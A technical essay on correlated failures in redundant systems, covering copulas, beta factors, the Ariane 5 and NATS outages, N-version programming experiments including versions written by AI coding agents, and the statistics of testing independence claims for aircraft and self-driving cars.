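| Chance per day that a given mast meets a gust this strong | Chance that the other does too, Gaussian copula | Chance if dependence persists | Underestimate of joint extremes |
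|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 13% | None |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.4% | 13% | 2.4 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 13% | 5.5 times |

In the last row, the Gaussian copula still gives a joint probability about 230 times that of the product rule. It is much better than assuming independence, but its error grows at the levels that break well-built masts.

A t copula avoids this by multiplying both bell-curve variables by the same random factor. A large factor pushes both towards their extremes, much as a severe condition does. The copula's degrees of freedom determine how often large factors occur. With four degrees of freedom and r = 0.5, its tail dependence is about 0.25. With r = 0 it is still about 0.08, so two uncorrelated loads can reach extremes together. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) also recommends extreme-value copulas, such as the Gumbel, for rare events like natural disasters.

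The standard measure of tail dependence considers only cases where both loads are equally extreme. In *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited*, Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016) argue that it can therefore understate the dependence in some copulas. They prove that it doesn't do so for the Gaussian copula, but they see the result as a further reason to use copulas with stronger tail dependence.

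If the records show only whether each of two channels worked, an analyst can adjust any of these copulas to match them. The choice of copula matters when the analyst extrapolates to heavier loads or larger groups, where the records are of little help.

### When to replace a fixed beta factor

A beta factor is adequate for two channels that will operate in conditions like those in the records. The other models are more demanding, but they are worth using in the cases below.

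| Model | Preferable when | What the analyst must know |
|---|---|---|
| List of conditions | A few recognizable conditions greatly change the failure probability | The share of demands in each condition, and each channel's failure probability there |
| Marshall–Olkin | Sudden events disable particular sets of channels during operation | The rate of each kind of shock |
| Common load | All channels face one load, or the group is large | How often each load occurs, and how strengths vary |
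| Copula | Channels face separate but related loads | Each load's distribution, and how often extremes coincide |

Listing the conditions lets an analyst estimate the probability of joint failure without waiting for joint failures to occur. In 10,000 demands, the two-condition system would probably have only about one. But about 100 of those demands would come in severe conditions, and each channel would fail on about 10 of them. The analyst could estimate θ from these single failures and square it to get the probability of joint failure in severe conditions, provided the channels fail independently under those conditions.

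A condition's share of demands can differ greatly from its share of time. Severe weather might occupy 1 per cent of the year but account for 30 per cent of the demands on backup generators, because it brings down power lines. With the same failure probabilities as before, two generators would then fail together on 3 in 1,000 demands, compared with 1 in 10,000 if demands were spread evenly over the year. Routine tests on calm days would give an estimate of 1 in 100 million.

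Demands within a broad category can also vary. Suppose each channel has a failure probability of 0.02 on half the severe demands and 0.18 on the other half. The average is still 0.1, but the average of the square is 0.0164 instead of 0.01. Treating all severe demands as alike would understate the probability that every channel fails by a factor of 1.6 for two channels and 2.9 for three.

### A condition missing from the list

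Suppose the two-condition list omits a flood that comes on 1 demand in 10,000 and disables every channel. Including it would raise each channel's failure probability only from 0.0011 to 0.0012, but it would double the probability that two channels fail together and multiply the probability for three by 11. An operator with records of 10,000 demands has a 37 per cent chance of never having seen the flood, and could not learn of it even from a perfect estimate of θ in the two listed conditions. TEPCO's tsunami estimate for Fukushima had a similar gap.

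Signoret and Leroy warn that analysts who ignore causes they can't identify risk being too optimistic, and they recommend broad models such as the beta factor for those causes. An analyst can remove the failures that the listed conditions already explain, then add a residual beta factor within each condition. With β = 0.05 in both conditions, the joint failure probability for two channels rises from 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, still below the 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ that includes the flood. For three channels, the residual term gives about 6 × 10⁻⁵, roughly half the true figure. An analyst who estimated β from records without a flood would have no way to know it was too small.

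## Design faults shared by separately built software

The input usually determines whether a computer program fails, since programs don't wear out. A program with a fault gives a wrong result or stops when it receives an input that exposes the fault, and it works correctly the rest of the time. A second copy has the same fault, so it fails on the same input.

Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, describe a software failure as a hidden defect plus the operating conditions that trigger it. Identical copies share every defect, but if they read different sensors, they may receive slightly different numbers, which may trigger the defect in only one copy. If the main program fails because of its own defect and a backup copy takes over and processes the same data, the probability that the backup fails too is 1.

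Extra copies still help against hardware failures, but a fault in the program they share is a single-member cut set, like the electricity supply that the two pumps shared, so adding copies can't reduce its probability. Shorthill and colleagues adjust a checklist for estimating the beta factor to allow for this. The hardware version can't give a value above 0.3, but their software version can reach 0.999.

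### Two guidance units on Ariane 5

The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's movements and the direction it is pointing. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the units had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other was running and ready to take over.

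The Ariane 5 software tried to store a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The engineers had reused software from Ariane 4, and Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster early in its flight. The number was too large and the program had no instruction for handling the error, so the active unit shut down. The backup had already shut down for the same reason one data cycle (72 milliseconds) earlier. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket veered off course and broke apart.

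The calculation that failed was meant to align the unit before launch and had no use in flight. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that crews could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably to avoid changing software that worked.

They had also looked for errors of this kind, found seven variables that could cause one, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that each was physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked these three against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification.

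The specification also required each unit to shut down after any error of this type. This makes sense for a random hardware failure, because the backup probably still works. But the cause was a software fault, so the rule shut down two units whose hardware was working. The Board traced the rule to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures and treating software as correct until someone showed otherwise. It recommended assuming that software is faulty until someone shows it is correct. It also recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data (ESA, *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*).

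### One flight plan and two shutdowns

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped the system that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control, and then stopped its backup. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel the Civil Aviation Authority appointed, explains how both failed.

The flight was from Los Angeles to Paris. To extract the British part of the route, the software had to find where the aircraft would leave UK airspace, and it accepted only points in the airline's original plan. It rejected the first two candidates because the European flight-planning system had added them later. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore put the exit from UK airspace before the entry. It detected that this was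 impossible and shut itself down to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers.

The backup received the same plan, went through the same steps and also shut down. NATS, the company that runs the system, found that this took less than 20 seconds in all. The software had processed over 15 million flight plans since 2018 without such a failure.

The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly meant to cover hardware failures. Restarting the system didn't help, because the plan stayed at the front of the queue and shut the system down again whenever engineers reconnected it. Automatic processing stopped for about six hours. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 800 in a busy hour. The failure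 affected more than 700,000 people.

The supplier agreed with hindsight that the design should have kept the backup from receiving a flight plan that had already stopped the main system. NATS defended the shutdown itself, because the software couldn't determine whether the problem was in one plan or many.

Separately written software might have helped here. NATS had told the supplier that the system must cope with duplicate names, but the supplier left the necessary logic out of the code. A second supplier working from the same requirements could have included it. On Ariane 5, by contrast, the specification omitted the new trajectory, so a second team might well have made the same mistake. NATS already uses separately written software in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but it told the CAA panel that the cost of developing, integrating and approving such software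 is a major constraint.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 versions

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming in 1978 as a remedy for software design faults. Several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. The system runs all the versions on every input and takes the majority answer, so with three versions the result is wrong only if at least two fail. If reliable versions failed independently, two would very rarely fail on the same input.

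John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The program receives radar points and checks 15 conditions, many of them geometric, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who repeated the experiment with AI, describe the procedure in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 bits of output differed from those of a reference program.

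Six versions never failed. The worst failed 9,656 times, and the average was about 700 failures. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. The last column of the table shows the joint failures expected from the versions' separate failure rates if they failed independently.

| Versions that failed on the same input | Inputs, out of 1 million | Expected with independence |
|---|---|---|
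| 2 | 551 | About 126 |
| 3 | 343 | About 0.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 361 | About 0.001 |

The statistical test compares the total with its expected value. Multiplying the probabilities that each version works gives P₀, the probability that none fails on a given input. P₁ is the probability that exactly one fails. The probability that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. Multiplying this by the number of inputs, T, gives the expected count, μ. If K is the observed count,

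z = (K − μ) / √(μ(1 − μ/T))

The denominator, about 11 here, is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. The observed count exceeds the expected value, μ, of about 126 by about 100 times that amount, so z is about 100. Chance alone would rarely produce a z of 3.

The counts also show how much voting would help. Averaged over all 2,925 ways to choose three of the 27 versions, at least two of the three fail on about 37 inputs in a million. That is 19 times better than the average single version, but if the versions failed independently, the rate would be about 1.1 in a million, an improvement of more than 600 times. Ron and colleagues note that the same team later traced most of the coincident failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in particular geometric calculations.

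### What supporters of the method objected to

Avižienis and other supporters of N-version programming argued that the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment hadn't followed the disciplined development process the approach requires, and that stricter acceptance tests would have removed many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption that versions fail independently, which underlay predictions of very high reliability, and hadn't concluded that the approach was useless.

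The objection about testing is partly right. A version that fails on 700 inputs in a million has an 87 per cent chance of passing 200 random tests, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of passing 10,000. Stricter tests would have excluded many of these versions or forced their programmers to correct them. But random tests tend to miss faults that only rare inputs trigger, and passing them is no reason to think that separate teams' remaining faults are unrelated.

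Ron and colleagues cite Hatton's argument that several versions can be worth having even if their failures are dependent, and the 19-fold improvement supports this argument. Whether the improvement justifies the cost depends on how much more reliable one version would become if a developer spent the whole budget on it.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

The students at the two universities could make the same mistakes without copying each other. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). They treat each version as a random draw from all the programs a team might write. For an input x, let θ(x) be the fraction of those programs that fail on it. The probability that two teams working separately both fail on x is θ(x)², so harder inputs raise the joint failure probability just as severe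 conditions do.

In a hypothetical example, several teams separately write a geometry program with three types of input. They all use the same general method, method A, which is prone to errors when points lie almost in a straight line.

| Type of input | Share of inputs | Chance that a version fails | Contribution to failures of one version | Contribution to joint failures of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
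| Points well apart | 90% | 0.0001 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Points close together | 9% | 0.0002 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Points nearly in a line | 1% | 0.05 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The product rule gives 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ for two versions, too low by a factor of 68. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average pair failed together about 36 times as often as it would have if failures were independent.

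The model already treats the teams as completely separate, so keeping them apart more strictly can't remove the dependence between their programs' failures. That dependence would fall if θ(x) varied less between inputs. In the example, a developer could reduce this variation by giving every team a tested procedure for points that lie nearly in a line. This would make the programs more alike but reduce their joint failures.

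*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a programmer and a reviewer. A fault escapes if the programmer makes it and the reviewer misses it, and both may do worse on difficult cases.

### Teams that use different methods

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to versions developed by different methods in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989). Each method has its own θ(x), so the covariance can be negative, as it was for the channels that had trouble in storms and heatwaves. Suppose some teams use method B, which works well when points are nearly in a line but loses accuracy when they are close together.

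| Type of input | Share of inputs | Method A fails | Method B fails | Contribution to joint failures, one version of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points well apart | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Points close together | 9% | 0.0002 | 0.006 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Points nearly in a line | 1% | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The product rule gives a joint failure probability of 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ here, so the mixed pair fails together a little over half as often as independent versions would. Two method A versions fail together about 115 times as often as the mixed pair, and two method B versions about 15 times as often, with a joint failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶.

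Mixing methods isn't always best. On average, a mixed pair's probability of failing together is no higher than the geometric mean of the probabilities for the two same-method pairs, but it can be higher than that of the better pair. If method B had trouble with exactly the same inputs as method A, but less often, two versions of method B would be the better choice.

A negative covariance also requires that no input misleads both methods. Suppose the specification has an ambiguous sentence that affects 1 input in 1,000, and 5 per cent of the versions built by each method misread it. This adds only 0.00005 to each version's failure probability, but it adds 0.001 × 0.05², or 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, to the joint failure probability, making it about 12 times its previous value and 6 times the product rule's estimate.

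The formulas describe averages over all the programs that teams might write, but a real system contains one particular pair. Each version either fails on a given input or doesn't, so the pair's failures may overlap completely or not at all. A developer who chooses two methods with a negative covariance may still get two programs with the same fault.

### A channel that may be perfect

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a case where multiplying probabilities is justified. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012) considers a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state, for example by shutting down a reactor. Channel A is complex and probably contains faults, while channel B is so simple that it may contain none.

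Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it has some fault that could make it fail in service. If B is perfect it never fails, and neither does the system. The system can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect:

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

The probability that A fails on a demand can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect, because B either has a fault or doesn't before the demand arrives, and a difficult demand can't change that. The probabilities that A and B each fail on a demand can't generally be multiplied, since a demand that is hard for A may also be hard for B.

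If p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01, the limit is 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby assume here that an imperfect B fails every time A does. If an imperfect B really failed on only 1 demand in 10,000, multiplying by that figure as well would give 10⁻⁹, but this would require assuming that A and an imperfect B fail independently, which Littlewood and Rushby avoid.

The probability p_B that channel B has a fault can represent either the fraction of faulty channels among all those a company might build by the same process or an assessor's degree of belief about this one channel. It isn't a failure rate, and no number of demands will measure it directly. To justify a low value, engineers have to make B small enough to check completely, which might be possible for a channel that only compares a temperature with a fixed limit. They can prove mathematically that its code meets the specification or, if it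 has few possible inputs, test them all. A record of faultless channels from the same process would add support.

After a proof, the specification may still be wrong, the proof software or the compiler may have a fault, or the conditions assumed in the proof may not hold in service. The Ariane engineers relied on a similar but smaller argument when they left three variables unprotected, and they hadn't tested it against the new rocket's trajectory. An assessor who sets p_B at 0.01 puts the combined probability of these problems at 1 in 100.

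Assessors are also unsure of p_A and p_B, and one mistake could make both estimates too low. A hazard that is missing from the requirements for both channels would do this. Littlewood and Rushby allow for it with a third figure, C, the probability that the reasoning about both channels is wrong together. They assume that the system then always fails:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

If C is 1 in 10,000, the limit rises from 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and most of it comes from C. Improving either channel would then lower the limit only slightly. The assessor would gain more by having other people check the requirements that the channels share.

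The approach suits systems with a simple safe action. The flight-plan system had to process every plan correctly to keep traffic moving. A channel that could do this would probably be too complex for anyone to claim it was perfect.

### Programs written by AI models

AI models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such versions fail independently in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave 224 programming-contest problems to twelve models, asking for solutions in five languages with three styles of instruction. They discarded the 41 per cent of programs that failed a few basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem.

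A single program passed every test for its problem 88 per cent of the time. A majority vote of five programs raised this to 91 per cent. That gain was 0.44 of what independent failures would have given, so with independence the rate would have been roughly 95 per cent. For a vote of three, the fraction was almost the same, at 0.43.

The choice of model made the most difference. When all five programs came from one model, the vote achieved only 0.24 of the possible gain. Changing the language helped a little, and changing the instructions barely mattered. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which passed every test on 98 per cent of problems. The strongest pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97 per cent when their programs voted together.

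Nogueira and colleagues used contest problems because they have precise specifications, so ambiguity should cause fewer shared failures than in most real software. They inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same basic mistake, so versions that fail on different tests can still share a fault. They left out the largest models available at the time.

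Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI models, including stronger ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 69 combinations of coding agent (a tool that lets a model write and test a program by itself), model and language. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs. The models did well individually, and 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent (z = 29).

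The 21 programs that failed form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of those pairs combined different languages and different agents. The most common fault, found in many programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A faulty program would therefore report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

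Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a vote of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. They call the results clear evidence in favour of N-version programming with coding agents, but these figures make voting look more useful than it was. One program caused more than half of all the failures, and the other 47 averaged only about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program. Of the groups that never failed, 10,296 included at least two programs that were faultless by themselves, so the vote could not have gone wrong. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million instead of 131.

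Developers also use AI models to review code that other models wrote. Ghanem suggests testing whether a reviewing model tends to miss the faults that the programming model makes, by comparing how often it misses those faults with how often it misses faults from another source. If it misses 50 per cent of the programming model's faults and 20 per cent of the others, faults escape 2.5 times as often as independence would predict. Ghanem expects this dependence when both models come from the same family, but presents it as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested across programming, defence and security testing together. A mathematical proof or a program that checks fixed rules has less in common with the model that wrote the code, but helps only with the kinds of fault it covers.

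## How much testing an independence claim needs

Because their programs failed often, Knight and Leveson could show that the failures weren't independent. Safety-critical systems need much lower failure rates, and engineers have to test for longer to learn anything about rarer failures.

### The 3/p rule

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. The probability that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. Setting this to 0.05 gives

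n = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

An engineer who sees no failures in 3/p trials can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p, because a system with a failure probability of p or higher has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that test. The same rule works for hours of operation and failure rates per hour. Confidence of 99.99 per cent requires 9.2/p trials without a failure. If the system fails once during the test, 95 per cent confidence requires 4.7/p trials, and if it fails twice, 6.3/p. Running only 1/p trials is not enough, because a system with a failure probability of p has a 37 per cent chance of completing them without a failure.

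A system slightly better than the target will probably not pass. A system whose true failure probability is half of p has a 22 per cent chance of completing 3/p trials without failing. If the probability is a tenth of p, the chance is 74 per cent. The rule also assumes that test conditions match service conditions and that nobody changes the system. Strictly, the count has to start again after a software update.

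### Where the saving comes from

Suppose a system's two channels must not fail together more than once per 100 million hours on average, a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Showing this directly takes 300 million hours without a joint failure, which is about 34,000 years for one system, or 340 years for 100 systems running day and night.

If each channel fails in 1 hour in 10,000 and the failures are independent, the product rule also gives 10⁻⁸. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁴ takes 3 × 10⁴ hours per channel, which 100 systems could complete in under two weeks. For 95 per cent confidence in both claims together, the engineer can test each channel to 97.5 per cent confidence, which takes 3.7 × 10⁴ hours per channel. Testing both channels then takes about 1/4,000 of the hours needed to test the pair.

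The reduction in testing comes entirely from assuming independence. Testing two channels separately doesn't show how often they fail together, so the records are consistent with any joint failure rate from zero to 10⁻⁴ per hour.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimated how much redundancy could reduce testing for the neural networks that driverless cars use to recognize other road users. To show directly that such a system is much safer than German drivers, a developer would need at least 1.5 trillion hand-labelled camera images, and the labelling alone would cost over a trillion euros. With two networks that fail independently, 52 million images would be enough, at a cost of about 40 million euros. If the correlation between the networks' failures were 0.01, the developer would need 37 billion images.

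### Testing the assumption itself

The joint rate is the rate at which channel A fails, multiplied by the probability that channel B fails when A has failed. If A fails at 10⁻⁴ per hour, a joint rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour requires that probability to be at most 10⁻⁴. By the 3/p rule, engineers must observe 3 × 10⁴ failures of A, with B working every time. Since A fails once in 10,000 hours on average, collecting those failures takes 3 × 10⁸ hours, as long as the direct test.

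Other figures give the same answer. Suppose A fails at a rate of a per hour, and the target for B's failure probability when A has failed is b. The engineer needs 3/b failures of A, which take 3/(ab) hours. Since ab is the joint failure rate, the test takes 3 divided by the joint rate, however the engineer divides that rate between the channels.

The table shows how slowly the evidence accumulates when both channels run side by side and never fail together.

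| Hours of joint running | Average number of failures of A | 95% upper limit on the chance that B fails when A has |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 3 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 30 | 10% |
| 3 million | 300 | 1% |
| 300 million | 30,000 | 0.01% |

The amount of testing in the first row was enough for each channel separately, but it can't rule out that B fails more than half the time when A has failed.

Gottschalk and colleagues reached the same conclusion by looking at the correlation between the two channels' failures. To get most of the saving from two channels, a developer must show that this correlation is no larger than each channel's failure probability. Even if the true correlation is zero, showing this at 95 per cent confidence takes almost as many images as the direct test, about 2.7 divided by the joint target.

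### Butler and Finelli's argument

The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli had made this case for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered requirements such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails. With 10 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear, on average.

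Butler and Finelli then considered whether engineers could predict the failure rate from the progress of debugging. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as programmers removed six faults. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it to the required level, 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input for a program that runs 10 times a second. The programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. For the best of six programs, finding the last fault would take 45,000 years. Both estimates rest on the generous assumption that the line stays straight.

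Combining several versions avoids the problem only if engineers can assume that the versions fail independently. If three versions each fail on 1 input in a million, run once a second and take a majority vote, the system failure rate is about 10⁻⁸ per hour when failures are independent. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 0.01. The vote fails whenever any two versions give wrong answers together, so no pair can have a joint failure probability above the system's. Engineers who can't assume independence have to show that each pair's probability is extremely small, which requires the original test.

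Butler and Finelli warn that a long record without joint failures does not prove independence. Suppose each version fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour and joint failures occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour. If testers ran the system for 100 years, they would have a 92 per cent chance of seeing no joint failures. If they then assumed independence, they would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

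Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can therefore refute independence in programs that fail fairly often, but they can't confirm it at the low failure rates aircraft require. A formula that predicted joint failures from quantities engineers can measure would help, but someone would have to confirm it at those rates too, on many sets of programs. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept lower reliability requirements or stop trying to demonstrate by experiment that systems meet the current ones.

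The argument has an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can process test inputs quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average time to the first failure is over a million years in operation but 1.3 years in testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

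### Mobileye's approximate independence

Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed a way to validate a car's sensing without billions of miles of driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets a target of 10⁻⁹ dangerous sensing mistakes per hour, a thousandth of the rate it gives for fatal accidents with human drivers, 10⁻⁶ per hour. It estimates that testing this directly would take about 10⁹ hours, or 30 billion miles. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take three times as long.

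Their design has three sensing subsystems based on different technologies. Each judges whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. A subsystem makes a "miss" if it judges a dangerous situation safe and a "ghost" if it judges a safe situation dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't require the mistakes to be fully independent. They call two mistakes c-approximately independent if

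P(both happen) ≤ c × P(first happens) × P(second happens)

The majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three pairs, so if each subsystem misses with probability at most p, the probability of a majority miss is at most 3cp². The same holds for ghosts, which gives

P(dangerous mistake) ≤ 6cp²

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that on the order of 10⁵ hours of data would be enough, with each subsystem tested separately. If p is 10⁻⁵, the limit is 6c × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target only if c is at most 1.67. But c was 83 in the earlier example where 1 per cent of demands came in severe conditions, and about 36 for the average pair of Knight and Leveson's programs.

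The method would still work with a larger c if engineers knew its value. With c at 100, each subsystem would need a p of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, which would take 2.3 million hours to show. This is ten times as long as with c at 1, but still far less than the direct test. However, c can grow as the subsystems improve. Suppose 1 per cent of each subsystem's misses coincide with a miss by any given other subsystem, whatever p is, and the same holds for ghosts. Then c is 0.01/p, the limit becomes 0.06p, and p has to be 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, which would take 180 million hours to show.

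Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue for a low c from the physics of the sensors rather than measuring it. Bad weather affects cameras more than radar, while metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They argue that fog would tend to make the camera miss objects and the lidar detect objects that aren't there, so the two wouldn't make the same mistake. This is a good reason to expect less dependence, but it doesn't establish whether c is closer to 1.5 or 15.

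Measurements by Gottschalk and colleagues give some idea of how much different inputs can reduce the correlation between two networks' errors. For pairs trained to recognize handwritten letters, the correlation was 0.71 with shared training data and 0.58 with separate data and different designs. Networks that viewed three-dimensional digits from different angles had an average correlation of about 0.25. They also trained networks with a penalty for making the same errors. At the strongest penalty, the correlation fell below 0.3, but accuracy fell from 91 to 72 per cent. These were small networks with error rates of roughly 10 to 30 per cent, so the results don't carry over directly to cameras and radar. But for c to stay below 1.67 when p is 10⁻⁵, the correlation has to be below about 7 in a million.

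Later statements from Mobileye and its then owner, Intel, leave out the factor c. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), an Intel paper, describes one subsystem with cameras and another with radar and lidar. Weast supposes that each goes 10⁴ hours between failures, multiplies the two figures to get 10⁸ hours for the pair, and expects 100 vehicles to prove each subsystem's figure in a few months. Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, an undated company page, likewise puts the data needed for each subsystem at tens of thousands of hours. Mobileye also ran separate test fleets for the two subsystems, as its *AV safety demands true redundancy* describes. Separate fleets can measure how often each subsystem fails, but not how often both fail in the same situation.

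Mobileye has since extended majority voting to decisions with more than two possible answers, such as the position of a lane. One system proposes an answer, a second checks it, and a third provides a replacement if the check fails. The final answer is wrong only if at least two of the three systems fail. In slides for investors, Mobileye states that the probability of a wrong answer is on the order of the square of each system's failure probability, if the failures are independent.

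A column that Smartlab reposted calls this approach "perhaps the most questionable element" of Mobileye's strategy, because the two subsystems' errors are not entirely independent.

Mobileye has also changed its target. According to aeemobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, a summary of a later Mobileye paper, the time between failures must be at least as long as for human drivers. Weast puts the human figure at about 50,000 hours per injury accident. A developer could show that rate directly with 150,000 hours of driving, or about 4.5 million miles at 30 miles per hour, without assuming independence. The independence assumption matters for claims that a car is hundreds or thousands of times safer than a human driver.

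### Ways to reduce the cost

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to shorten automated vehicle testing, says engineers must either verify independence or allow for dependence in their statistical model. It describes one option, the beta-binomial model, which lets the failure probability vary between occasions, as θ did in the earlier models of changing conditions. For two channels, this gives the same formula as the correlation ρ, so the engineer still has to find a value for ρ. Four methods can help, but each replaces independence with another assumption.

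Engineers can reduce the work of running and checking channel B by testing it only in situations where channel A has failed. In the example with severe conditions, A fails on 0.0011 of demands, so collecting 100 failures takes about 91,000 demands. B would also fail in about nine of those 100 cases, which is enough to reject independence and to estimate the joint failure probability within a factor of about two. Because the failures are real, the method also detects hazards that nobody has listed. It is much better at finding strong dependence than at proving weak dependence, which still takes thousands of failures.

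This targeted testing requires engineers to recognize A's failures without relying on B. If they look for disagreements between the channels, they will miss the cases where both made the same mistake. Recorded driving could supply many failures. Mobileye says it can draw on billions of miles from customers' driver-assistance systems. Three billion miles at 30 miles per hour would contain about 10,000 failures of a channel that fails at 10⁻⁴ per hour. But few cars carried lidar when Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote, and engineers can't test a lidar subsystem on drives recorded without lidar.

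Fault injection is faster because engineers can cause 30,000 failures of A, for example by covering a camera or cutting its power, instead of waiting for them to happen naturally. It is a good test of whether the rest of the system detects the loss and switches to B. As a test of independence, it assumes that the injected failures happen in the same conditions as natural ones. In the same example, the probability that B fails is 0.0011 when engineers disable A at random times, but 0.091 when A fails naturally. Fault injection would therefore understate the joint failure probability by a factor of 83, the same error as the product rule.

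In importance sampling, engineers simulate rare conditions more often than they occur, then weight the results to correct for this. Suppose severe conditions make up 1 per cent of real demands but half of 10,000 simulated ones. The simulation would produce about 50 joint failures, compared with about one in 10,000 demands with the real mix of conditions. Each severe demand counts as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, of a demand, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/10,000 = 10⁻⁴, which is correct. The estimate depends on engineers knowing which conditions matter and how common they are. If severe conditions really make up 3 per cent of demands, the estimate is about a third of the true value. If engineers leave out the flood from the earlier example, it is half the true value.

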